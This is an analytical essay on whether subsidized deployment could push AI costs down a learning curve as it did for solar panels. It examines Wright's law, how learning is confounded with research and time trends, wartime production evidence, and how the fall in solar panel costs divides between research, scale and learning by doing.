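# Can state-subsidized deployment push AI down a learning curve, as it did for solar power?

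## Experience curves, AI costs and the question about subsidies

A solar panel cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and about $0.38 in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*. Over much of that period governments paid companies to make panels and customers to install them, and a common reading is that these subsidies brought the price down. Some people now expect the same of artificial intelligence. The policy researcher Leia Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, compares the Chinese state's financing of AI companies with its earlier financing of solar and electric-car makers. In Wang's account, public money draws too many firms into one sector, they fight over prices, and the survivors' products are cheap enough to sell abroad. Wang sees the cycle starting again in AI, where competition among Chinese language models cut the price of using them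 by more than 90 percent.

Price cuts during a price war are weak evidence that AI is following solar, since companies may be selling below cost. The comparison holds only if making more AI lowers the cost of making it.

### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, published the pattern behind this hope in 1936. The cost of building a given airplane model at a given plant fell by a constant percentage each time the plant's cumulative production (the total number built since the first) doubled. As a formula, Wright's law is

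C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far, C(x) is the cost of the latest unit, C₁ is the cost of the first one, and b is a constant that sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate is the percentage that comes off with each doubling, which is 1 − 2^(−b).

At a learning rate of 20 percent, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32, a unit that costs $100 today will cost $80 once cumulative production has doubled and $64 after another doubling. After five doublings, when cumulative production is 32 times the starting total, it will cost about $33. Bringing the cost down to $10 takes a little over ten doublings, or nearly 1,300 times the starting total. Each doubling requires as many new units as have already been made, which is 100 for a factory that has made 100 and 100 million for an industry that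 has made 100 million. Public money therefore reduces costs far more when it is spent early in a technology's life than late.

Cumulative solar capacity rose from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to about 579,000 in 2019, nearly 21 doublings. Our World in Data puts the learning rate at 20 percent, an average over published studies. Applying Wright's formula to the 1976 and 2019 figures alone gives closer to 24 percent (the page's footnote calculates 19 percent from the same figures, but uses the wrong exponent). Over so many doublings, a few percentage points make a large difference. At exactly 20 percent, a watt of solar capacity in 2019 would have cost about a dollar instead of 38 cents.

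Most products do not become exponentially cheaper as output grows. Our World in Data gives bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants as examples. We therefore cannot assume that AI will get cheaper the way solar panels did.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, recounts how the Boston Consulting Group built a business on what it branded the "experience curve", telling clients in 1968 that costs fell by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, without limit. Wright had been more careful. He avoided calling his result a learning curve, and only one of his three explanations for it clearly involved an organization learning.

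### Why unit costs fall

Four things can lower the cost of a unit. The first is learning by doing, in which workers get faster and engineers find out which steps cause defects as they gain production experience. The second is economies of scale, because a bigger plant spreads its equipment and overheads over more units a year. The third is research, which can lead to a better design or process. The fourth is cheaper inputs, such as electricity or silicon, which lower the cost even if nothing in the factory changes.

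Learning by doing and economies of scale are easy to confuse because a company that makes a lot now has usually made a lot in the past too. Snyder (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, a set of course notes on high-tech industries, distinguishes them by pointing out that two firms of the same size today may have very different histories. For example, two identical factories might each make a million chips a year, though one is ten years old and the other opened last month. They would have the same economies of scale, but only the older one would have ten years of learning.

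Of the four, only learning by doing depends strictly on past output. Savings from scale depend on how much a plant makes now, so they shrink if a subsidy ends and production falls. Researchers can improve a design before anyone has built it in quantity, and input prices depend on other markets. Savings from learning by doing last after the subsidy ends, at least until workers forget what they learned.

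In practice a subsidy rarely works through learning alone. When a government guarantees a larger market, companies have reason to build larger plants, and research that saves a dollar per unit becomes worth more because the saving applies to more units. The resulting economies of scale and research can lower costs in a way that looks the same as learning on an experience curve. Learning, scale and research all contributed to the fall in solar prices. Even a government that only wants cheap panels should care which of them lowered the price if a research grant could have bought the same saving for less, or if the saving lasts only as long as the subsidized market.

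Extra demand can also raise costs for a while by bidding up scarce inputs. Solar prices rose for several years before 2013, partly because materials became more expensive (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, 2013). AI may face a similar squeeze. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

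Rockets show how far an industry's experience curve can differ from learning by doing. Using data on more than 4,400 launches, Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, found that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell by about 21 percent with each doubling of the total payload ever launched. Within a single family of rockets, where repetition ought to matter most, the cost fell by only about 6 percent per doubling. Since 1995, the shift of payload to cheaper rockets has contributed more to the decline than learning within each family. Treating the 21 percent as the effect of practice would therefore overstate it more than threefold. Even with good data, the effect of practice is hard to separate from other changes over time, because output usually rises over time too.

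### What AI companies produce

Solar firms make panels, while "AI" covers at least four products, each with its own cumulative output. Chip companies make accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. Builders and cloud companies put accelerators into data centers, which developers use to train models. The models then produce tokens, the units of text in which companies measure and price AI use. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

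China has gone furthest in treating tokens as an industrial product. People's Daily's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) compares a token factory to a power plant. The factory combines electricity, chips, data and models to sell tokens directly. Beijing's first token factory can make up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day. China was using more than 500 trillion a day by June 2026, according to its National Data Administration.

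Experience with one of these products does not necessarily lower the cost of another. A chip factory learns to improve its manufacturing, which raises its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A company can also learn to write software that answers more requests on the same chips, even in a year when nobody improves a chip.

A token from a 2026 model can also be worth far more than one from 2020, whereas a solar panel that produces a watt today does much the same job as one that produced a watt in 1976. Comparing token prices over time therefore requires a quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed level of capability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a 2026 study of token prices, compares GPT-3's launch price of $60 per million input tokens in June 2020 with a price of $0.10 for models of comparable or better quality by early 2026, a 600-fold drop.

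### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer a request. A developer pays for training a given model once, and pays for inference every time somebody uses it. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economics paper on automation, treats the decision to train a model as an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is

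(p − c) · U ≥ F

Here F is the training cost, U is the total use the developer expects over the model's life, p is the price of a unit of use and c is the cost of serving it. If training costs $1 billion and the developer earns $1 above the serving cost on every million tokens, it has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens, about two days of China's total token consumption, to recover the training cost.

The average cost of a unit of use is c + F/U, where c is the cost of serving one more request, F is the fixed cost and U is total use. This average falls as use grows, even if c stays the same. The fall is an economy of scale and involves no learning. A subsidy that brought in more users would immediately lower the average cost of AI in this way. Whether it would also lower c is a separate and harder question.

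F is much larger than the cost of the final training run for a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs took a share of roughly 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

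The companies for which figures exist also spent more on research computing than on inference. Epoch AI, relying partly on press reports, estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Z.ai spent about $183 million on research computing and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. Most of these companies' computing spending therefore went to work done once per model, whereas most of the cost of solar power recurs with every panel.

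### Frontier capability and diffusion

Frontier capability is the best performance any AI system achieves at a given date, whatever it costs. Diffusion is the spread of existing capability to more users and uses. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that any company can run them, are a good example of diffusion. By Epoch AI's measure, they have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

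The cost of running frontier AI models has risen, while the cost of matching a given level of performance has fallen. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The costs of batteries, computing and electricity never fell that fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on three benchmarks, and estimated that it had been rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

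The cost of an AI answer of a given quality can fall while the cost of the best available answer rises. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many of them, yesterday's best answer costs a tenth of what it did, and today's best costs ten times what yesterday's best used to. Solar has no close equivalent, because a buyer of electricity gains nothing from the most advanced panel if an ordinary one makes cheaper power. The most capable AI system can be worth a great deal even when it is expensive, so a fall in the cost of ordinary AI does not settle what happens to the cost of the most capable systems.

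### Three kinds of subsidy

A deployment subsidy lowers the price of buying or using a technology, as when a government refunds part of the cost of a rooftop solar panel or a company's token bill. A production subsidy lowers the cost of manufacturing, for instance through cheap land or loans for a chip factory. A research subsidy pays for research and development directly. A subsidy can belong to two of these categories. Public support for a data center is a production subsidy for tokens, but it is also a deployment subsidy for AI chips, because the operator has to fill the building with them.

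Governments often combine producer subsidies with policies that create demand. China gave its solar and electric-car supply chains generous producer subsidies over the past decade, and Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a dense set of policies alongside them that created demand. It is hard to tell afterwards which kind of support was responsible for the results.

The usual case for subsidizing an industry is that more production will "push it down its learning curve", as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer summarize the argument, until it can compete by itself. That alone does not justify public money, because a company that keeps everything it learns already has reason to sell at a low price at first and recover the money later. Snyder notes that Netflix learns from its viewers which new shows will appeal, and that its competitors never see the data. The stronger case for public money is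 spillover, which occurs when learning that one firm or country pays for lowers costs for others. A company has little reason to pay for its rivals' savings, but a government may have one if the rivals' customers are its citizens.

### The three claims

The expectation that subsidies will do for AI what they did for solar combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

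1. AI costs fall because companies produce and use more AI. If the savings come mainly from research that would have gone ahead anyway, extra use buys little of them. The answer may differ between accelerators and tokens.

2. A state can add enough production or use to matter. At a learning rate of 20 percent, a government that adds a tenth to the world's cumulative output lowers unit cost by about 3 percent. Private demand for AI is already growing very quickly, which makes a tenth a great deal to add.

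3. The savings raise frontier capability. They could do so by bringing in revenue that pays for the next model, or by making experiments cheaper, since developers use large amounts of inference in research and training. If neither effect is large, a subsidy could still put existing AI within reach of many more people and leave the best system no better than it would have been.

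## Telling learning by production apart from research and time

The usual evidence for learning is a graph of unit cost against cumulative output with logarithmic scales, so that each step along an axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount. Wright's law appears on this graph as a straight line with a slope of −b, and the line for solar panels is the best-known example. But any two quantities that each change at a steady percentage rate will always form a straight line on these scales, even if neither affects the other.

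### Two steady trends make a straight line

Suppose that cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, while cost falls at a steady rate m for reasons that may have nothing to do with output. After t years,

x = x₀ · e^(gt)  and  C = C₀ · e^(−mt)

The first equation can be rearranged to give the time, t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Putting this into the second equation makes time disappear:

C = C₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

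This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g. Between 1976 and 2019, the price of solar panels fell by about 12 percent a year and cumulative capacity grew by about 40 percent a year. As the continuous rates used in the formula, these are m = 0.131 and g = 0.337. The exponent is therefore 0.39, which gives the same 24 percent learning rate as applying Wright's formula directly. Someone who believed that solar panels became cheaper purely through laboratory research could fit the same line to these data.

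A learning rate estimated this way depends on how fast the market grew. If research had lowered solar prices just as quickly while capacity grew half as fast, the estimated learning rate would have been 42 percent. The same arithmetic can turn any trend in AI prices into a learning rate. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* fits token prices against time and finds that prices in the cheapest tier halve every 1.1 years. That trend would look like a learning rate of 27 percent if cumulative token output doubled every six months, or 15 percent if it doubled every three months.

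Nagy and colleagues, who credit this observation to Sahal, tested it on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They compared Wright's law with a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and with four other formulas. For each technology, they fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and checked its forecasts against later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the exponents they measured directly were very close to m/g.

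Nagy and colleagues also tested a formula that used only annual output, as if economies of scale explained everything. It forecast worse over short periods, which they took as a sign that learning matters too. They had few cases to test this on, because annual output in their data rarely fell by much.

Costs can be forecast without knowing which explanation is right. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used time alone to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, and could also estimate how large their errors were likely to be. Terzi and Nicoli used cumulative output instead. They project that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade if payload keeps growing by 13.3 percent a year. That projection may well prove accurate, but it does not show what would happen to the cost if a government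 paid for twice as many launches.

Output grows unevenly, and its ups and downs could in principle separate the effect of output from the effect of time. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that adding up past output smooths out most of them. In an industry expanding by 10 percent a year, the growth of cumulative output has only about a twentieth of the variance of the growth in annual output, according to a formula from that paper that Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also use in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). Cumulative output therefore grows at a nearly constant rate.

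### When a lower price raises output

Cost and output can also be linked in the opposite direction, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The economist William Nordhaus built this into a simple model. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that learning curves cause serious problems in the models economists use for climate policy. His model, as Lafond and colleagues present it, has one equation for cost and one for demand:

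C = C₀ · x^(−b) · e^(−at)

Q = D₀ · C^(−ε) · e^(dt)

Here b is the true effect of cumulative output, and a is the rate at which cost falls for outside reasons such as research. Demand Q grows at a rate d by itself, for instance because incomes rise. The price elasticity ε is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. The model assumes that price equals cost and that producers make exactly what people buy. Once growth settles down, cost falls at the rate m = a + b·g and output grows at the rate g = d + ε·m. Solving these two equations gives the exponent that the graph will show:

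m/g = (a + b·d) / (d + ε·a)

Suppose a product has no learning, so b is zero. Research lowers its cost by 10 percent a year, demand grows by 10 percent a year independently of price, and the price elasticity is 1. Output then grows by about 20 percent a year, half of it because the product is getting cheaper. A learning curve fitted to these data would have an exponent of 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 29 percent. After seven years the cost has halved and cumulative output has quadrupled, so each of the two doublings seems to have cut the cost by 29 percent. But if a government paid to double cumulative output, the extra production would not lower the cost.

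The false learning rate depends on how strongly customers respond to price. With the same research, it would be 21 percent if the price elasticity of demand were 2, and 50 percent if customers ignored the price.

The graph overstates learning even when some learning is real. If the true learning rate is 10 percent and the other numbers stay the same, the graph shows 33 percent. In Nordhaus's model, this happens whenever outside progress is lowering costs. Without outside progress (a = 0), the exponent equals b exactly, however strongly customers respond to price. The key unknown for AI is therefore how quickly costs would fall without faster growth in output. They would still fall, since chip designers and model developers do a great deal of research.

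Thompson found the same problem by simulation. He generated artificial data in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances while demand responded to price, and the standard regression still showed an effect of experience.

Reverse causation has already happened in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model near the frontier that cost roughly a tenth as much to run as its rivals. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) attributes the saving to more efficient model design and to quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. Demand then surged because tokens had become cheap enough for jobs such as bulk document processing and real-time translation. A graph of token prices against cumulative tokens would make this look like learning by doing, although the price cut came first.

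### Adding research to the curve

One response is to put research into the equation. A two-factor curve has the form

C = C₀ · x^(−b) · R^(−c)

where R is the research stock, meaning past research spending added up, usually with a deduction each year for knowledge that has gone out of date. The exponent b gives a rate of learning by doing, and c gives a rate of "learning by searching", the percentage by which cost falls when the research stock doubles.

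Studies of electricity generation that use these curves tend to find higher learning rates for research than for deployment. *The impact of R&D on innovation for wind energy* estimated a learning-by-doing rate of 5.4 percent and a learning-by-searching rate of 12.6 percent for wind farms in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, found generally higher rates for research across a range of generating technologies. A later study of onshore wind in seven European countries, *Mills of progress grind slowly*, estimated rates of 2 to 3 percent for learning by doing and 7 to 9 percent for learning by searching.

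These rates are much lower than the 20 percent quoted for solar, and a government relying on them would spend more on research and less on deployment. But they are sensitive to assumptions. The rates in *Mills of progress grind slowly* changed a great deal with the assumed speed at which knowledge goes out of date, which nobody observes directly.

The effects of output and research on cost cannot be separated when both grow steadily together. Suppose both grow by 20 percent a year while cost falls by about 9 percent a year. Any pair of exponents that adds up to about 0.5 then fits the data equally well. Output could have a learning rate of 29 percent and research no effect, or the reverse, or each could have a learning rate of 16 percent. More years of the same growth would not settle the question, but a period in which only one of them grew could. AI companies have been increasing their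 research spending and their output at the same time, so a two-factor curve for tokens would have the same problem.

Adding a time trend instead has the same problem. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula combining Wright's law with steady progress over time. It fitted past data well but made large and erratic forecasting errors, and they dropped it from their comparison. Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007), in *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves*, found that adding a time trend could sharply reduce the estimated effect of experience on the cost of renewable energy. The estimate changed less in models that already included research, because the time trend mostly picked up the effect of research.

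Research may itself depend on output. According to Lafond and colleagues, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large chemical company and found the tightest link between cost and production experience in products that had their own research projects. If larger output prompted the research, a two-factor curve would attribute to research savings that a deployment subsidy could have brought about. But Funk and Magee found that many technologies improved substantially before anyone sold them, when there was almost no production to learn from.

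### Production in the Second World War

The best way to test whether output lowers costs would be to raise the output of some products for reasons unrelated to their cost, then cut it again. The United States came close to this between 1940 and 1945. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed at the front. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output of many weapons jumped, leveled off and then fell, so cumulative output no longer closely tracked time.

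Production of Ford's M-20 armored car began in May 1943, reached 400 vehicles a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. Labor per vehicle kept falling throughout, in a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative output on logarithmic scales. If economies of scale had been the main cause, labor per vehicle should have risen when production dropped.

Lafond and colleagues collected three sets of wartime data. The first gives monthly labor hours per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, including unpublished records from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, many from a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives. The third gives contract price indices for ten parts of the War Department, seven of which they used in the main estimate.

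They then estimated how much of the change in cost was associated with growth in cumulative output and how much with a steady trend over time. The learning rates in the table are converted from their exponents.

| Wartime data | Learning rate ignoring time | Learning rate allowing for time | Share of cost reduction due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 16% | 14% | 67% | 33% |
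| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and outside progress over time contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs. After they allowed for both, the current rate of production had almost no effect on cost. Our World in Data cites the study as showing that cumulative experience drove the decline in prices, which leaves out the roughly equal contribution of outside progress. The war made the effects of experience and time unusually easy to separate, yet in two of the three datasets, omitting time nearly doubles the estimated learning rate.

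The evidence for experience is weaker in the contract prices than in some of the other data. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each part of the War Department its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. They also had to guess how much of each product American factories had made before the war. In an online appendix published in 2021, they report that an error of a factor of two would not change the main conclusion, but if the true amounts were 20 times lower, the time trend would explain the whole fall in contract prices.

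Measuring learning by labor hours may also exaggerate it. When Thompson gathered better data on the shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships, he found that most of the gain in output per worker came from more equipment.

The study had no data on research into individual products, so its "experience" includes any research that grew along with a product's output. It is therefore stronger evidence that buying more of a product makes it cheaper than it is evidence of learning by doing in the strict sense. The factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers. Boeing, for example, froze the main design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of the 6,981 it would make. An AI company may replace its model several times a year, and each replacement may make some of what it learned about running the old one useless.

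We also can't infer much about the wider economy from savings on individual weapons. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, a measure of output for a given amount of labor and capital, fell by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945. It argues that the focus on learning by doing has obscured the harm. A subsidy that draws engineers and electricity into AI could likewise make tokens cheaper while raising costs elsewhere.

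### Tests for AI

As with wartime orders, researchers could look for a jump in AI output caused by outside demand rather than falling costs. If a government barred its companies from buying foreign accelerators, for example, they would order more domestic ones even if those had not become cheaper. If the cost of domestic chips then fell faster than that of similar chips elsewhere, that would point to learning. The evidence would be weaker if the government increased chip research at the same time, as it probably would. A subsidy for token use could also provide a test if it brought extra customers to some providers and not others for reasons unrelated to their costs.

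Researchers can also check whether the cost of an unchanged product falls. What's New Under the Sun's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes a study by Levitt, List and Syverson, who followed a car assembly plant for a year with no major change in its production technology. Defects fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in a straight line on logarithmic scales. In one case, workers traced a badly fitting part to a plastic molding that varied in shape, and fixed it by adjusting the chemical mix. When a second shift started after a week's training, its defect rate on the first full day matched the first shift's, because the plant's procedures already included what earlier workers had learned.

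The closest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model running on the same type of chip for a year or two. Because the model and the chip stay the same, a fall in the cost of running the model cannot come from improvements to either. It could still come from software that researchers elsewhere wrote, so the test rules out some causes but does not isolate learning by production.

Comparing producers with different amounts of experience, as economists have done for makers of memory chips, helps separate learning by production from the effects of research and time. Two companies might run the same open-weight model on the same chips, though one has produced a hundred times as many tokens. If experience matters and companies keep what they learn to themselves, the more experienced one should have lower costs. But a gap could have other causes, such as better management. In wartime shipyards, the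 speed at which costs fell varied more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that good management helped. A well-managed AI company would also attract more customers and so gain more experience. Comparing how each company's costs change as its output grows is therefore safer than comparing companies' costs at one moment. Finding no gap would not rule out learning, because companies may copy each other.

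Finally, if experience lowers costs, costs should fall more slowly once output stops growing, whereas progress from outside research should continue at the same pace. The slowdown would be gradual because cumulative output would still grow quickly at first. If token output had been growing tenfold a year and then stayed flat, cumulative output would more than triple in the first flat year, then grow by about 70 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third. The wartime evidence on slowdowns is mixed. Labor hours on Ford's armored car kept falling after production dropped, but Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle bomber plant stopped improving when the plant cut production, and he rejected cumulative output as the cause of the plant's earlier gains.

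Demand for AI has been growing so quickly that it may not level off soon. An acceleration in token output can serve as a test instead. If experience lowers costs, they should fall faster after output speeds up. The speedup has to come before the faster cost decline, because a price cut like DeepSeek's also makes output speed up.

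## What subsidies did to the cost of solar panels

Several governments subsidized solar power in different ways over the decades. The United States funded research and bought early panels, Japan and Germany paid people to install panels, and Chinese cities helped companies build factories.

### Who paid, and when

Early solar panels went to customers who needed electricity where cables could not reach. Satellites carried them from 1958, and use on the ground overtook use in space only around 1980, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). Panels were still very expensive. In the 1970s the US Department of Energy set up the Flat-Plate Solar Array Project to develop cheaper ones, and one generation of its panels cost between $14 and $56 per watt in 2015 dollars.

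In 1994 Japan began paying households about half the cost of a rooftop system, and it lowered the share as prices fell. Germany followed in 2000 with a feed-in tariff, a law that obliged grid companies to buy solar electricity for 20 years at a fixed price far above the market rate. Germany installed about half of the world's new solar capacity in 2009 and more than two-fifths in 2010, nearly all of it under the tariff. Buyers were sensitive to the rate. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) shows that German sales fell after the government cut the tariff in 2012, even though panels were still getting cheaper.

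Japan, Europe and the United States made most of the world's solar panels until the early 2000s, according to *The Role of Industrial Policy in the Renewable Energy Sector* (Gerarden, Reguant and Xu, 2025). Chinese companies then overtook them. Nahm (2023) traces China's solar industry to provincial and local governments, which invested in factories that sold mainly abroad. China's share of the world's solar cell production rose from 14 percent in 2006 to 60 percent in 2013, while the world market grew eighteen-fold, according to ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020). European subsidies were therefore paying for panels from factories that Chinese local governments had helped fund. When European governments cut their subsidies after the financial crisis, the value of Chinese solar exports dropped sharply, and Beijing turned to subsidizing installation at home.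 By 2023 China was installing 217 gigawatts a year, about as much as the rest of the world combined.

Panel prices fell by 91 percent between 2004 and 2019, and by 75 percent in the five years after 2010. The decline was steadier over the longer run. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that making a panel cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. That is a fall of about 9 percent a year in the first period and 11 percent a year in the second. The decline sped up somewhat around the time German and Chinese money arrived, but most of the fall in dollars per watt had already happened.

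The experience curve implies that one country's purchases can have only a fairly modest effect on cost. A country that buys half of all the panels ever made has doubled cumulative production, which cuts the cost by a fifth at solar's usual learning rate of 20 percent. Germany came close to that share for only a few years.

Recent prices also overstate how far the cost of making panels has fallen. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, found that solar was the most heavily subsidized of 15 industrial sectors between 2005 and 2024, and that prices in 2024 were too low for several Chinese manufacturers to break even. It attributes part of the price decline to excess factories that subsidies had encouraged companies to build. The subsidies averaged only 3.2 percent of manufacturers' revenue, so if they caused much of a 90 percent fall in price, they must have done so indirectly,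 by changing what companies built and how they built it.

### What made a panel cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues broke the cost of a silicon panel into quantities that an engineer can measure. A panel consists of cells, each made from a thin slice of silicon called a wafer. In slightly simplified notation, the cost per watt is

C = k / (A · η · y) · [A · v · p + A · m + s · K^(−0.27)]

Here A is the area of a wafer, η is the panel's efficiency (the share of the sunlight that it turns into electricity) and y is the yield, which for solar is the share of wafers, cells and panels without faults. A higher efficiency or yield gives more watts for the same spending, so it lowers every part of the cost. The three terms in the brackets are costs per cell:

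- Silicon costs depend on v, the volume of silicon used per unit of wafer area (including waste), and p, its price.
- Other materials, such as glass and aluminum, cost m per unit of area.
- Labor, electricity and equipment get cheaper per panel as the plant's annual output K grows. The exponent of −0.27 means that doubling the plant's size cuts this cost by 17 percent.

The remaining letters, k and s, stand for physical constants and the general level of plant costs.

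Assigning savings to each variable is harder than it looks, because thinner wafers save more money when silicon is expensive. The value of one improvement depends on which others have already happened. Kavlak and colleagues handle this by using an average of each cost over the whole period. The change in cost due to one variable is

ΔC = Σ Lᵢ · ln(gᵢ′ / gᵢ)

where gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the factors by which the variable multiplies cost i at the start and the end. Lᵢ is the logarithmic mean of cost i, which is its change in dollars divided by the change in its logarithm.

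The cost of silicon, for example, fell from $10.88 per watt in 1980 to $0.56 in 2001, which gives a logarithmic mean of $3.48. The means for other materials and for plant costs are $3.91 and $4.94, so the three total $12.33. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent over the same years, which multiplied all three costs by 8/13. The natural logarithm of 8/13 is −0.486, and multiplying it by $12.33 gives a saving of about $6, or 24 percent of the total $25 fall in cost.

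| What changed | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of saving, 1980–2001 | Share of saving, 2001–2012 | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% | Research |
| Silicon use (cm³ per cm² of wafer) | 0.25 | 0.086 | 0.04 | 15% | 8% | Research |
| Wafer area (cm²) | 90 | 156 | 243 | 11% | 16% | Research |
| Cost of other materials | – | – | – | 22% | 14% | Half research, half scale |
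| Silicon price (per kg) | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% | Chip industry, then scale |
| Plant size (megawatts a year) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% | Scale |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |

(The general level of plant costs accounts for the small remainder.)

The last column of the table depends on judgment. Kavlak and colleagues counted an improvement as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from repeating routine manufacturing. They counted savings from larger plants and bulk purchases as scale.

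Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012 to research, 22 percent to scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. Adding up the individual variables by the same rules gives 61, 19 and 7 percent for 1980–2001, and 43, 47 and 7 percent for 2001–2012. Scale is therefore slightly ahead of research in the later period, although Kavlak and colleagues describe it only as approaching research in importance. The shares for 1980–2012 mostly reflect the earlier period, because $25 of the $28 fall in cost came before 2001. The 2001–2012 shares are probably the better guide to what large subsidies can do, because plants grew 75-fold in those years.

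Learning by doing in the strict sense accounts for a small share of the fall in cost in both periods. Practice on the factory floor may also have helped companies cut thinner wafers with less waste and make larger ones. Even if it produced all of those savings, it would account for only about a third of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. The often-quoted learning rate of 20 percent is therefore a poor measure of what factories learned by repetition.

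Estimates of how much larger plants reduced costs depend heavily on the model. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46 percent of the saving between 1980 and 2001 to larger plants. Kavlak and colleagues, who extended his approach, attributed 8 percent to them. Nemet had assumed that all of a panel's costs fall as plants grow, whereas Kavlak and colleagues applied economies of scale only to costs other than materials. Data for the early years are also thin. The 1980 cost of $29 is an average of two estimates, $22 and $36.

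Kavlak and colleagues conclude that policies to expand the market, such as feed-in tariffs, contributed about 60 percent of the fall in cost. This figure combines the savings from scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that companies paid for about half of the research and did so because the market was growing. If private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about a third. Both figures include every saving that came from a larger market, even those due to customers who would have bought panels without a subsidy, so they are better read as upper estimates of what subsidies for buyers achieved, given how the study divides up research.

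As much as 23 percent of the saving may have come from advances outside the solar industry, mainly in chipmaking, which solar subsidies did not pay for. Until the mid-2000s solar companies made their panels largely from silicon that chipmakers had rejected as too impure, and they borrowed chipmakers' methods for growing and slicing silicon crystals.

### Subsidies in Chinese cities

A cost breakdown shows which improvements made panels cheaper, but not whether companies would have made them without public money. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by comparing Chinese cities. They searched a database of Chinese regulations and found 78 city-level solar subsidies, which 43 of the country's 358 cities had adopted by 2020. Of these, 61 paid for installation, 27 supported production and 12 supported innovation, and some did more than one. Beijing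 offered one yuan per watt for solar installations in 2010, Hefei paid 12 percent of the cost of new production lines, and Guilin gave 10,000 yuan to companies that earned official recognition for a research center.

Cities that subsidize solar may already have a growing solar industry, so comparing them with an average city would be misleading. The study uses synthetic difference-in-differences to reduce this problem. For each group of cities that adopted subsidies in the same year, the method builds a comparison group from cities that never did, giving more weight to those whose solar industry had been developing along a similar path. The estimated effect is how far the subsidized cities pull ahead of this group after the subsidy begins. This estimate would still be too large if officials had backed local companies because they knew the companies were about to expand.

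Cities with any kind of subsidy produced 64 percent more solar patents than they otherwise would have, or about eight more a year in an average city. The gap remained 13 years later. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that the effects depended heavily on the type of subsidy. Their estimates convert to increases of about 140 percent in patents and 45 percent in the number of solar companies from production subsidies, and about 190 and 50 percent where a city also subsidized innovation. Revenue, production capacity and exports also rose more with both subsidies than with production subsidies alone. Installation subsidies had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures, although they did reduce local air pollution.

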